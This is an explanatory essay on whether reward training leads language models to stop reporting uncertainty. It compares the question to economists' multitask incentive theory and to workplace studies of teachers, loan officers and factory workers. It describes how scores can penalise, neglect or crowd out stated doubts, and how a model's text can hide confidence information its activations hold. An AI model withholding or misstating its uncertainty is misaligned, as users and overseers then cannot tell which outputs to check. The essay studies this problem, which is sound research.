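# Whether rewarding measurable outputs discourages AI systems from reporting uncertainty

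## How reward training works and what counts as reporting uncertainty

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. Developers shape those probabilities partly through reward training, which scores the model's outputs and makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more common. The scores mostly measure what a person or a program can easily check, such as whether an answer matches the key or software passes its tests. A statement like "I am not sure about this" is much harder to score, and many training procedures give it no credit. Some researchers therefore worry that reward training produces models that answer well but are bad at warning users when an answer may be wrong. Economists have long had a similar worry about employees whose bonus depends on the measurable part of the job.

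### How a score changes a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, mostly from the web. The resulting model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a pretrained Llama model. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Developers therefore train the model further on example questions and answers, until it replies to a prompt instead of continuing it.

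Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each new output a score, called the reward. The main model then writes new answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Researchers call the main model the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. This design allows admissions of doubt. Their reward depends on how the human raters judged similar admissions, which only experiments can determine.

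Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives two typical cases, running unit tests on code and checking a multiple-choice answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) analyses the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Lambert, whose team coined the name in 2024, reports that China's DeepSeek used about 5 per cent of the computation for its reasoning model R1 on training after pretraining, and that leading developers have since devoted a growing share to reinforcement learning. Developers often combine the two methods, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1's training, which used both automatic checks and reward models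 of human preference.

Both rest on the same step. The model writes several outputs, the procedure scores them, and training raises the probability of those that beat the average. Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question and two are right, so that the average reward is 0.25. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

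The standard deviation here is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in the group, so if all eight answers fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. GRPO also applies the same advantage to every word in an output, whether the word is part of a useful deduction or an irrelevant remark.

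### Being uncertain, having a signal of it, saying so

An uncertainty report is any output that tells a user or overseer that the model may be wrong, does not know or sees a problem. It takes three forms:

- Abstention is declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know".
- Stated confidence is a probability or phrase by which the model says how likely its answer is to be right.
- A flagged concern is a statement that a task is flawed, unfinished, unverified or risky. It can accompany an answer that the model gives without hesitation.

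Discussions of whether models report uncertainty tend to conflate three things. A model is uncertain about a question when it spreads its probability over incompatible answers, so that it gives conflicting answers if asked fifty times. It has an internal signal of uncertainty when some quantity within a single run tracks how likely the answer is to be right. It reports uncertainty when that information appears in the text it produces.

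The simplest internal signal is the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages this probability over the answer and calls the result internal confidence. Researchers can also train a probe, a small statistical model that takes the network's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to an output.

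Each of the three can fail while the others work. A model that learned a false date in pretraining may give that date fifty times out of fifty, with a high internal signal and a confident sentence. The sentence accurately reports the model's confidence even though the date is wrong, so training the model to be more candid would not help.

Sometimes the signal is at fault because it tracks something other than whether the answer is wrong, such as an error in an earlier step. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted an error in an early step of multi-step arithmetic problems and trained probes on small models of three to eight billion parameters. Given one corrupted and one clean problem, the probes ranked the corrupted one higher more than 98 per cent of the time. But they did little better than chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a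 wrong answer.

A model's activations may also contain information about whether its answer is correct that its text does not reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models of seven to eight billion parameters to answer questions, without mentioning confidence. In one model, the reading from a probe of its activations correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers the model gave over repeated attempts. Yet the pattern of activations that predicted correctness was almost unrelated to the one that predicted the confidence the model stated when asked (their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones). This suggests that the stated confidence draws on little of the available information, at least in models of this size.

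A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models do use it. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an option to decline. The models declined mostly when the probability of their first answer had been low, as if applying a threshold. When the researchers shifted the activations of one model, Gemma 3, in the direction typical of high confidence, it declined less often.

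A model's stated confidence of "60 per cent" may reflect its willingness to stand by an answer more than a 60 per cent chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or withdraw it. The verbal rating, on a ten-step scale, was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 53 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. The probability the model assigned to the answer was higher for the right one 62 to 80 per cent of the time. The rating did better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, and four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

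### Measuring whether confidence is accurate

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model states 90 per cent confidence, it is right nine times in ten. In a hypothetical example, one model answers ten questions and gets six right, stating 90 per cent confidence in five answers and 50 per cent in the other five. A second model gives the same ten answers but states 60 per cent confidence in each.

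| Answer | Outcome | Varied confidence | Squared error | Constant confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 5 | wrong | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 6 | right | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 7 | right | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.16 |
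| 8 | wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 9 | wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 10 | wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | 60% right | 70% | 0.21 | 60% | 0.24 |

A model's Brier score is the average of its squared errors. Each error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, so the varied model, at 0.21, outperformed the other, at 0.24.

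Expected calibration error (ECE) gives the opposite ranking. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. Four of five answers are right in the 90 per cent bin, and two of five are right in the 50 per cent bin. Both gaps are 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. The constant model has a single bin, with 60 per cent confidence and 60 per cent accuracy, so its ECE is zero.

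But the constant model does not help someone decide which of the ten answers to double-check. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that binned measures give a perfect score to a predictor that returns the average for every question. If the varied model had stated 80 and 40 per cent instead, its ECE would also have been zero and its Brier score would have been 0.20. The Brier score would still be above zero because answers with an 80 per cent chance of being right are wrong one time in five. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that the stated confidence is useful.

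In practice the errors can be far larger than in the table. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports models that got only 16 to 29 per cent right on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of multiple-choice questions, and overstated their confidence throughout. The ECE of their stated confidence was 0.29 to 0.58 higher than the ECE of their word probabilities. Some models fail to give a usable figure at all. In a pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, the best prompt found for SmolVLM got a readable confidence score on one item in five.

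### A coding agent that is 60 per cent sure

A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs programs on its own to complete a software task. Suppose one has to fix a bug, and its patch, the set of changes it makes to the code, passes every test it can see. Suppose also that the agent has an internal signal that accurately puts the chance that the patch is right at 60 per cent. Here "right" means passing the hidden tests that determine the reward, which may not capture everything the user wanted.

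Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard reward for training such agents: 1 if the final patch passes all the hidden tests, 0 if it fails any. *SWE-Master* (2026) spells out what the tests contain. Some reproduce the bug and fail until the agent fixes it; the others pass already and check that the patch breaks nothing else. The agent's main options then look like this:

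| What the agent hands over | What the reward measures | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The patch alone | The patch | 0.6 |
| The patch, with "I am about 60 per cent sure this is right" | The patch | 0.6 |
| The patch, with "the bug report does not cover empty files, so I guessed" | The patch | 0.6 |
| No patch, with an explanation of the doubt | The unchanged code, which still has the bug | 0 |

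Abstaining costs the agent 0.6 in expectation. The stated confidence and the flagged concern cost it nothing and earn it nothing.

Xu and colleagues use a more refined reward, but it still comes entirely from running tests on code. It weights the tests by difficulty and gives credit for useful intermediate versions of the code, which raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software tasks, from 34.6 to 38.3 per cent.

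Training also affects the extra sentence, because the advantage applies to every word of the output. The sentence becomes more likely when the patch passes and less likely when it fails. If the sentence comes after the patch and cannot affect it, these changes cancel out over many samples, so the test reward doesn't directly favor adding or dropping the sentence. However, many developers also penalize length, so including the sentence slightly lowers the total reward. Weight changes that improve the patches could also make the sentence more or less likely.

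Whether the patch passes its tests is hard information, which a third party can check and score. The agent's doubt about empty files is soft information, which the agent can state but the receiver cannot check when rewarding it. The 60 per cent figure is between hard and soft information, because nobody can verify a single figure but a scoring rule can compare many of them with outcomes. Economists have a separate theory of when a listener should believe purely soft information.

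Rewards of this kind might therefore make uncertainty reports rarer, make the remaining ones less accurate, or both. Either effect can occur without the other. One agent might flag very few problems and be right about each of them, while another might report 95% confidence in every patch, however likely the patch is to work.

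## The multitask incentive problem in economics

Employees whose bonus covers only part of their work are in much the same position as the coding agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) set out the standard economic model of this problem. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills tested. In the model, either side can be right, depending mainly on how the teacher's tasks compete for effort.

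### The model

An employer hires a worker who has several tasks. (Economists call them the principal and the agent, but this "agent" is a person.) The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, which gives a list of efforts, or effort vector, t = (t1, t2, …). The other parts of the model are:

- B(t), the expected benefit to the employer.
- C(t), the private cost to the worker in fatigue, boredom or lost time. It is convex, so each further unit of effort costs more than the one before.
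- x = μ(t) + ε, the signals that the employer sees, such as test scores. The function μ turns effort into average results, and ε is normally distributed noise.
- w = α·x + β, the wage. There is a commission rate α for each signal, and β is a fixed sum.
- r, the worker's aversion to risk. A worker with r = 0 cares only about average pay.

Noise matters because it makes pay uncertain. A worker who dislikes risk would accept a somewhat smaller sum in exchange for certainty. Holmstrom and Milgrom chose a utility function for which the difference is exactly half of r times the variance of pay. In terms of certain money, the worker's payoff is then

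α·μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½·r·Var(w)

The employer receives B(t) and pays an average wage of α·μ(t) + β. Adding the two payoffs makes the wage cancel out, which leaves a joint surplus of

B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·Var(w)

The fixed sum β only determines how the two sides share this surplus. The problem is therefore to find the commission rates that maximise the surplus, given that the worker will choose the efforts that maximise the worker's own payoff.

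The same economists had proved in 1987 that a wage that rises in a straight line with results is optimal when the worker adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results accumulate, so the model's use of such a wage is not an arbitrary simplification. They thought the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a period of up to about a year.

### Pay when the employer can see only one task

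Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t1, and higher-order thinking, t2. The test measures only basic skills, so the score is x = t1 + ε1, where the error ε1 has variance σ1². The school chooses a single commission rate, α1.

Subscripts on B and C stand for rates of change. B1 is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and C1 is the cost of that effort to the teacher. C11 is the rate at which C1 rises as the teacher puts more effort into basic skills. C12 is the rate at which effort on one task makes the other more costly. It is positive if the tasks compete for time and energy, and negative if work on one makes the other easier.

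The teacher adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it pays:

C1 = α1 and C2 = 0

The school pays nothing for higher-order thinking, so the teacher works on it only until more of it would become a burden, where C2 = 0. Suppose the school raises α1 and the teacher puts one more unit of effort into basic skills. If the tasks compete, this pushes C2 above zero, and the teacher cuts t2 by C12/C22 to bring it back to zero. The cut makes teaching basic skills easier, so C1 rises by K = C11 − C12²/C22 instead of by C11. Raising α1 by one unit therefore produces 1/K more units of effort on basic skills.

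Each of those units is worth B1 to the school and costs the teacher α1. It also loses B2·C12/C22 on the other task. Meanwhile the higher commission makes pay riskier, at a marginal cost of r·σ1²·α1. At the best rate the net gain equals the cost of the risk:

(B1 − α1 − B2·C12/C22) ÷ K = r·σ1²·α1

Solving for α1 gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) ÷ (1 + r·σ1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

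The numerator is the value of the measured task minus the value lost elsewhere when the worker does more of it. The loss is large when the unmeasured task matters a lot (high B2) or competes strongly with the measured one (high C12). It is small when C22 is high, because a slight cut in the unmeasured task then restores the balance.

The denominator reduces pay to account for risk. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk, the noise in the measure, and K. When K is high, effort responds weakly to pay, so the employer has to impose a lot of risk to get a little more work.

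The formula accounts for whether effort on one task makes the other harder or easier for the worker, but not for whether the two tasks are more valuable together. A school may think that basic skills are worth much more to a pupil who can also reason, but paying a teacher for basic skills does not lead the teacher to teach reasoning.

### A worked example

Suppose each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer (B1 = B2 = 1), C11 = C22 = 1, and the worker doesn't mind risk (r = 0). Let e1 and e2 be the worker's efforts relative to the level supplied on a fixed wage, so a negative number means less work than on that wage. The cost of moving away from that level is ½e1² + ½e2² + C12·e1·e2, so a fixed wage produces a surplus of zero.

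When C12 = 0.5, the best commission is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An employer who ignored the unmeasured task would set it at 1, the full value of the measured task. The worker would then do 1.33 units more of the measured task and 0.67 units less of the unmeasured one. The employer would gain a net 0.67 in value, but the change would cost the worker 0.67, so the surplus would be no higher than with no incentive. At a commission of 0.5, both changes in effort are half as large. The gain in value falls to 0.33 and the cost to 0.17, so the surplus is 0.17 higher than with no incentive.

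| C12 | Best commission | Surplus at best commission | Measured effort at commission of 1 | Unmeasured effort at commission of 1 | Surplus at commission of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.06 | +2.78 | −2.22 | −0.83 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | +1.33 | +0.67 | 1.33 |

With C12 = 0.8, the tasks are closer substitutes, and a commission of 1 shifts so much effort to the rewarded task that the worker and employer's combined payoff would be higher under a fixed wage.

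With C12 = −0.5 the tasks are complements, as they might be if planning a lesson on fractions also made it easier to teach pupils to reason about them. Paying for the measured task then raises effort on the unmeasured one too. The best commission is 1.5, more than the measured task is worth by itself.

Risk aversion lowers these figures but doesn't change the pattern. When C12 is 0.5, raising r·σ1² from 0 to 1 reduces the best commission from 0.5 to 0.29.

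In the economic model, whether rewarding a measurable output harms an unmeasured one depends on the sign of C12. Whether a trained AI model has anything corresponding to C12 is a separate question.

### When a fixed wage is best

In the example, the best commission falls towards zero as C12 approaches 1. At that limit, an hour of effort is equally burdensome to the worker on either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked through this case with a builder remodelling a house. They assumed that the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and that the job is worthless to the owner if the builder puts no effort into those qualities.

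Even the smallest bonus for punctuality then makes the builder put every hour into finishing on time, and the job loses its value. A penalty for punctuality would make the builder ignore the deadline. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer one task to the other and is willing to divide the hours as the owner asks. The best contract therefore has no incentive pay, even if the builder does not mind risk.

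This conclusion depends on the builder doing some work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people take some pleasure in working up to a certain point and need incentives only beyond it. If even the first hour were unpleasant, a builder on a fixed wage would do no work, and there would be no effort for a bonus to misdirect. Models with a single task can usually ignore effort that needs no incentive because it does not affect their results, but it can determine the results when there are several tasks.

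They offered the result as an explanation for why few home remodelling contracts include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor its quality. In a survey of research on incentives in firms, Prendergast (1999) predicted more broadly from the theory that employers will typically not use explicit performance contracts for complex jobs, because workers in those jobs can shift their effort in many ways.

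A fixed wage can also be best when the employer has a perfect measure of one task. If the unmeasured task were worth 3 in the example with C12 = 0.5, the formula would give a commission of −0.5, so the school would charge teachers for good test scores. But if teachers can lower the scores without effort, they will do that to avoid the charge, and the rest of their teaching won't improve. The school's best choice may then be to pay nothing for scores.

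### Other remedies

If the employer can find a way to measure the neglected task, it can pay for that task too. In the example with C12 = 0.5, commissions of 1 on both tasks would raise each effort by two thirds of a unit and produce a surplus of 0.67, four times what the employer can achieve by paying for one task alone.

A noisy measure of the neglected task still helps. Suppose that r is 1 and that the test of basic skills has no error. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula then gives these rates:

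| Error variance in measuring higher-order thinking | Best commission for basic skills | Best commission for higher-order thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No usable measure | 0.5 | 0 |

The commission for basic skills falls even though the test measures those skills perfectly throughout. An employer therefore can't work out the right reward for one task by studying that task alone.

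Without a second measure, the employer can weaken the competing incentive, which in the formula means cutting the commission from 1 to 0.5. It can also remove competing activities. Many offices ban personal phone calls during working hours, partly because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of the day. Holmstrom and Milgrom expected more such rules in jobs where performance is hard to measure, and suggested that this explains some of the rigidity of bureaucracies.

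Ownership can also make strong sales incentives less dangerous, because a franchisee who neglects a restaurant's long-term value bears the loss. A salaried manager with the same commission could neglect the restaurant to increase sales, and the company would bear the loss. At the time, franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay.

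The employer can also split the tasks between jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered two identical workers and many small tasks, and found that each task should be one worker's responsibility and that one worker should take all the tasks that are hardest to measure. The other worker can then receive strong incentives for the easily measured tasks, because that job has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weaker incentives and works less intensely.

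Holmström and Milgrom acknowledged that their model of job design "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", since it lets the employer group tasks in any way. In practice, a machine operator who decides how many parts to make also decides how carefully to make each one. Reporting doubts about one's own work may be equally hard to assign to someone else. An inspector can judge a part independently, but only the operator knows which parts felt wrong as they were being made.

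### Measures that miss the target

In the examples so far, the test is an accurate if noisy measure of basic skills, and the harm comes from neglecting something else. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, examined contracts that pay for something other than the employer's objective and showed that they generally fall short of the ideal, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure is related to the objective.

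Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, give a simple version based partly on Baker's later work. Teachers can spend time on good teaching, t1, or on activities that mainly raise exam scores, t2, such as drilling likely questions. Leaving out noise, learning and scores are

learning = f1·t1 + f2·t2
scores = g1·t1 + g2·t2

Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 1 to both learning and test scores, while an hour of drilling adds 2 to scores and nothing to learning. Let the teacher's cost of effort be ½t1² + ½t2², where t1 is hours of teaching and t2 is hours of drilling, so that neither activity makes the other harder. If the school pays a bonus of 1 per point, the teacher spends one hour teaching and two drilling. Learning rises by 1, but the effort costs 2.5, for a net loss of 1.5. The best bonus is (f1·g1 + f2·g2) ÷ (g1² + g2²), where f1 and f2 are the effects of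 an hour of teaching and of drilling on learning, and g1 and g2 are their effects on scores. In this example the best bonus is 0.2, which yields a surplus of only 0.1. Paying for learning directly, if the school could, would yield 0.5.

Here C12 is zero, so the distortion would remain even if teachers had unlimited energy for both activities. The distortion comes from the mismatch between what raises scores and what raises learning. A test that predicts learning well when nobody is paid for the results can still be a poor basis for pay, because the bonus encourages whatever raises scores with the least effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention an extreme case from 1989, in which a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

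### Evidence from workplaces

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) is the field study closest to the reporting of uncertainty. It examined a large American bank that changed the pay of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division in 2005. The officers had previously screened applications for a fixed salary. The bank cut that salary by a fifth and added a bonus based half on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. As a safeguard, officers lost their eligibility for the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory.

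A loan officer has hard information about a business applicant, such as a credit score, and soft information, such as an impression from interviewing the owner. When a bank tied its officers' pay to the volume of loans they made, they made 31 per cent more loans, and the loans were 15 per cent larger. The hard information on approved loans looked as good as before, but the default rate rose by 24 per cent. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that the officers had overlooked unfavourable soft information.

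That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers had no record of the officers' impressions and inferred the change from the defaults, some of which resulted from larger loans. The bank also assigned officers to groups by which of two old personnel systems covered their branch, rather than at random, although the groups' applications and loans had looked alike in the previous year.

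The bonus drew effort away from interviews, and it also discouraged officers from acting on bad impressions they had already formed, because an officer who rejected an applicant lost the credit for that loan. Competition for effort, the mechanism in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, explains only the first effect.

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a cleaner test of the model, conducted in five Chinese factories. The researchers offered 126 workers output bonuses worth about 40 per cent of their base pay, and secretly had inspectors check every unit. Output per hour rose by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. Among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage, output rose by 29.0 per cent and the defect rate by 97.0 per cent. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7 per cent and the defect rate did not change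 significantly in statistical terms. The researchers attribute this to piece-rate workers already producing about as much as they could.

As Hong and colleagues point out, most earlier studies had found little or no trade-off of this kind. They think the main reason is that workers in those studies knew the employer could see the unpaid part of the work. Hossain and List ran an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. In another example, an academic journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, got no worse, but their reports to the authors, who didn't know them, became slightly shorter.

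Muralidharan and Sundararaman found little sign of distortion in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial compared 200 government primary schools where teachers could earn bonuses for improvements in maths and language scores with 100 where they could not. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of a teacher's annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

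Before looking at the results, the researchers thought distortion might be small in India, for two reasons. First, an earlier survey had found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. When people do so little work without a bonus, the extra effort a bonus produces can outweigh the distortion. Second, in an education system centred on exams, preparing pupils for a test may not differ much from ordinary good teaching.

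The design of the scheme probably helped too. The bonus depended on the average improvement of all pupils, so teachers could not concentrate on a few near a threshold. Outside teams ran the tests, and some questions presented familiar material in an unfamiliar form, so pupils could not rely only on memorised exercises. The result shows that a carefully designed bonus can avoid obvious harm where effort is low, but it is weaker evidence about a cruder bonus for people who already work hard.

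Score-based pay caused harm in a trial in 234 private schools in Pakistan. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity* (Brown and Andrabi, 2022) compared a flat 5 per cent raise with raises of 0 to 10 per cent that depended either on pupils' test scores or on a manager's overall judgement of the teacher. Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. But under score-based pay, teachers spent five times as much class time on test preparation and shouted at pupils more, and pupils reported less love of learning. Pay based on managers' judgement slightly improved pupils' social and emotional development.

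A manager's judgement can thus reward work that no test measures, but the benefit depends on the manager. Brown and Andrabi could not detect any effect on pupils for the worst fifth of managers. Workers must also trust the employer to pay what the judgement warrants, because outsiders cannot verify it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) showed that better objective measures can sometimes justify putting more weight on subjective ones. The better measures make the continuing relationship more valuable to the firm, which then has less reason to break its promise to pay.

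## Where the economic model fails for a trained model

The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gets tired, dislikes risk, can turn the job down and chooses how to spend the day. It is unclear whether any of this is true of a language model in training, but researchers often apply the theory to AI anyway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the problem of specifying a reward "closely related" to the principal–agent problem, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title. In 2019 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described the reward model as an incomplete contract, one that leaves out some of what the designer wants. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work mostly conceptual and sets up a mathematical version in which the language model is the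 agent.

Unmeasured behaviour could suffer in a trained model, as the analogy predicts, but for a different reason. The reason matters because some of the economists' remedies depend on features of the worker that a model lacks.

### Reporting is cheap and checking is not

In the 1991 model, a worker neglects an unpaid task because it takes effort. But competition for effort can hardly explain why a coding agent leaves out "I am about 60 per cent sure this is right", which would add only about a dozen words at the end of a long job. It can explain why the agent has nothing useful to report, because finding out whether its patch handles empty files means writing and running a test, which takes steps that could have gone into the patch.

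A reward can therefore suppress a report in three ways:

- Penalty: the report lowers the score, as when the coding agent explains its doubts instead of handing over a patch. A milder penalty arises if human raters prefer confident summaries.
- Neglect: the report leaves the score unchanged, as the agent's note about empty files does.
- Crowding out: finding out what to report uses effort that the score pays for elsewhere. Say the agent has 50 steps left. If it spends them on the patch, the chance of passing rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If it spends them checking very large files, which the hidden tests don't cover, the chance stays at 0.6. Training favours working on the patch, and the agent never learns that large files are a problem.

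Under neglect, even a tiny reward for useful reports would make a difference, because no incentive opposes it. It would fail against crowding out if it were worth less than the 0.1 the agent gives up by checking. A penalty persists until the developer changes the score or outweighs the penalty with a reward.

Only crowding out is the multitask problem in the economists' sense. A cap on steps makes tasks compete much as a working day does.

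*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a game in which one language agent bears the cost of making queries, while the answers mainly help the next agent in the team. The researchers measure separately whether agents gather information, pass it on and use it. This separation also matters for studying uncertainty reports, because a count of warnings would not distinguish an agent that withheld a problem from one that never looked for it.

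### Risk aversion and secret scoring

Basic reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase its average reward. An output that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise gets, on average, the same update as one that always scores 0.5, so the policy corresponds to a risk-neutral worker (r = 0). The distortion remains, since it is present in the economists' model even when r = 0.

It does remove one remedy, which is to keep workers guessing about what the employer will reward. Bentham recommended this in 1830 for civil service examinations, because candidates who can't predict the questions have to study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, worked out when it helps. Their worker has two tasks and knows which one is easier. The employer doesn't know, and wants a balance of both. If the employer announces a commission for each task,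 the worker can concentrate on the easier one. So the employer instead announces that a coin toss will decide which task earns the higher rate, and keeps the result secret until the work is done. A worker who puts all their effort into one task may then earn very little, and can insure against this by working on both.

Suppose that a unit of effort on the harder task is 20 per cent more burdensome, and that the coin toss selects one task to be paid at a rate of 1 and the other at 0. Their formulas then give:

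| Worker's risk aversion (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

A worker with r = 0 cares only about the average rate, which is 0.5 for each task, so they ignore the harder task, as they would if the employer openly offered 0.5 for both. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open contract does better than the coin toss whenever the worker is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks. An open contract also does better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks.

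A trained policy is in the same position as the worker in the top row. Imagine a developer who scores each of the coding agent's outputs either on its tests or on the accuracy of its warnings, at random and without telling the model which. In policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, the basic update is the reward multiplied by the direction in which the weights must move to make that output more probable. The direction doesn't depend on the scoring rule, so the expected update is

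½ · (test score) · direction + ½ · (warning score) · direction = (average score) · direction

If a patch without a warning scores 1 on tests and 0 on warnings, its average is 0.5. A slightly worse patch with a good warning might score 0.9 and 0.8, for an average of 0.85. Training favours the patch with the warning, but it would do so equally if the developer openly used the average every time. The warning gains from counting for half the score, and the secrecy contributes only noise. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the equality approximate. It also fails if the prompt states the scoring rule, since the model can then learn a different response to each rule.)

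The same arithmetic makes random audits attractive. A developer who can check only one warning in twenty can choose which ones at random and multiply their rewards by twenty. This gives the same expected update as checking every warning, though with much more noise.

### Wages that a policy cannot refuse

An employer uses the fixed sum β to offer enough for the worker to take the job. A policy can't decline training, and adding a fixed sum to its rewards has no effect on what it learns. If the developer adds 10 to every reward, the group average also rises by 10, so every advantage stays the same. A fixed wage with no bonus therefore corresponds to no training signal.

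Economists would advise weakening the incentive for a measured task when another important task goes unrewarded, but a developer using GRPO can't do that by shrinking the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so halving every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The developer would instead have to train for fewer steps, take smaller steps, or penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour.

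Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage also assumed that the builder would do some work without a bonus. The closest equivalent in a model is a habit from earlier training, which can persist without being rewarded. Pretraining text includes many people hedging and admitting ignorance, and developers can include "I don't know" among the example answers they train the model on next.

An AI model's habit of admitting doubt is more fragile, however, than the builder's willingness to work, which doesn't depend on past contracts in the 1991 economic model. If later training wears away the habit, removing the reward that caused this won't bring it back. Two AI models trained on the same reward could also report doubts at very different rates because their earlier training differed.

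### Updates instead of choices

Perhaps the biggest difference is that the worker considers the contract and then chooses what to do. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people wrongly picture a reinforcement learning agent treating reward the same way. He focuses on policy-gradient methods, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a developer rewards an agent for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. The agent need not acquire any tendency to pursue reward for its own sake.

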